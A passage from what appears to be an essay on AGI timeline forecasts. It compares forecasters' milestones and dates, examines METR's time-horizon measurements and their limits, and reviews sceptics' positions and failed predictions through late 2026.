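| Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats strong professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Patel, on Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Metaculus | A single system passes four kinds of test | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, on Kokotajlo | A company would give up its engineers before its AI | Median mid-2028, as of April |
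| Zvi, on Christiano | AI far better than people at almost everything | 1 in 3 within a year, if nobody slows down |

The forecasts differ partly because they define the milestone differently. An automated coder could exist years before a machine that assembles model cars, and even longer before full automation. But definitions don't explain why Christiano's date is much earlier than that of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, since his milestone is harder.

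Forecasters also change their minds often. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how timelines shortened in late 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, lengthened during 2025, and shortened again in early 2026. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked well-known forecasters with similar definitions, and found that everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Its writer adds that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way their next change will go, because if they can, they should make the change now.

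### METR's time horizons

Many of the early dates rely on measurements by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists a 50% time horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. METR later put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March 2026, at 16 hours or more.

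A working year is about 2,000 hours, so going from a 16-hour horizon to a one-year horizon takes seven doublings. Estimates from 2026 put the doubling time at about four months. If that pace holds, a one-year horizon would arrive in 28 months, in mid-2028. At seven months per doubling, the average for 2019 to 2025, it would arrive in spring 2030. It would take two decades only if each doubling took about three years. Critics who predict a distant date therefore have to argue either that progress will slow greatly or that the measure misses something important.

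There is a good case that it does miss something. METR considers its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its tests contain too few long tasks. In March 2026 it also corrected a modelling choice, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. And succeeding half the time is a low standard for most jobs. Lifland and colleagues say it's unclear which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that people disagree strongly about whether the trend will speed up. They now prefer to track how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies and extrapolate that trend. To use invented numbers, if AI makes engineers twice as fast today and that 100% gain doubles every six months, they will be five times as fast in a year. Such estimates depend on reports from the companies' own employees, who are not a neutral source.

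Long tasks can also be easier than their length suggests. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) predicts a 50% horizon of years to decades on such tasks by the end of 2026. It raises its estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. But a commenter on the LessWrong copy thought the models did well mostly because the tasks were easy to split up. A project that a manager could split among a thousand strangers may take years of human work without anyone needing to keep track of it for more than a week. A video editor's job is harder to split up because most of its difficulty lies in what the editor gradually learns about one employer.

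Even people who work with these numbers have guessed too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), a METR researcher revisits forecasts for 2026 that she made on January 14. About a month later, her software engineering forecasts already seemed "much too conservative" to her.

### Where the sceptics stood at the end of 2026

Yann LeCun hasn't changed his mind. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that at the beginning of October he called the head of Anthropic "deluded". After the Riemann announcement, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied on November 22 that no car can yet drive itself everywhere, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours and companies have billions of hours of driving data (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate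 Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026). He added that no robot comes close to what an 8-year-old can do without training.

One user answered that the 17-year-old had 17 years of training. This is the upbringing claim, and it weakens LeCun's comparison just as AlphaStar's human games weakened Bouchard's. Another user pointed out that driverless cars already carry paying customers, but LeCun's standard of driving anywhere is stricter, and his remark about robots still holds. His examples show that something is missing but not how long it will take to develop, and he gave no date.

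Gary Marcus also kept to his view in September 2026, when he denied that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. That claim is about the present, so someone could agree with it and still expect AGI in 2029. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in an interview that AGI was about a decade away. The interview predates the systems of 2026, so it's weak evidence of what he thinks now. A decade is also shorter than premise 4 requires.

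The writer Ramez Naam asked in September 2026 where the "intelligence explosion" was, and read the results on real research tasks from OpenAI as flat. In November, Hanania used a chart of Naam's in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* to argue that the steep curves of METR and others can mislead. (Mechanize, which Erdil co-founded to automate work, sponsored the post.) Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if METR said that progress had doubled. In 2025, Erdil predicted roughly this slowdown, but it can have other causes, such as a shortage of chips or falling prices.

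Several sceptical predictions about ability have failed. Bouchard wrote in 2025 that AI agents were unlikely to improve rapidly, but METR's horizon then more than quadrupled between GPT-5 and Mythos Preview. Bouchard's claim about novel ideas and Veres's claim about tasks with few examples to copy also failed. Zvi reports in *AI #189* that in October 2026 OpenAI published solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, using an average of three hours of computing per problem. Optimistic predictions have failed too. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrongly predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months.

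Most of the sceptics' failed predictions are about proofs, programs and puzzles, where a computer can check each attempt quickly. The predictions that still hold are about work where checking is slow or a matter of taste. Zvi calls AI "remarkably bad" at writing even in the week of the Riemann proof, and says in *AI #197* that the latest Astra model is smarter than the one before but less useful in many ways. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also used the difficulty of checking to explain slow progress on driving in 2023. This difficulty is a better basis for a long timeline than any single example the sceptics give, but it would still have to last for decades while companies spend heavily on robots and on ways to judge work that has no answer to check against.

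Erdil's predictions for 2027 will test part of the case. He expects AI that can beat any game on Steam, a large online video game shop, and robots that do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, about as fast as a person.
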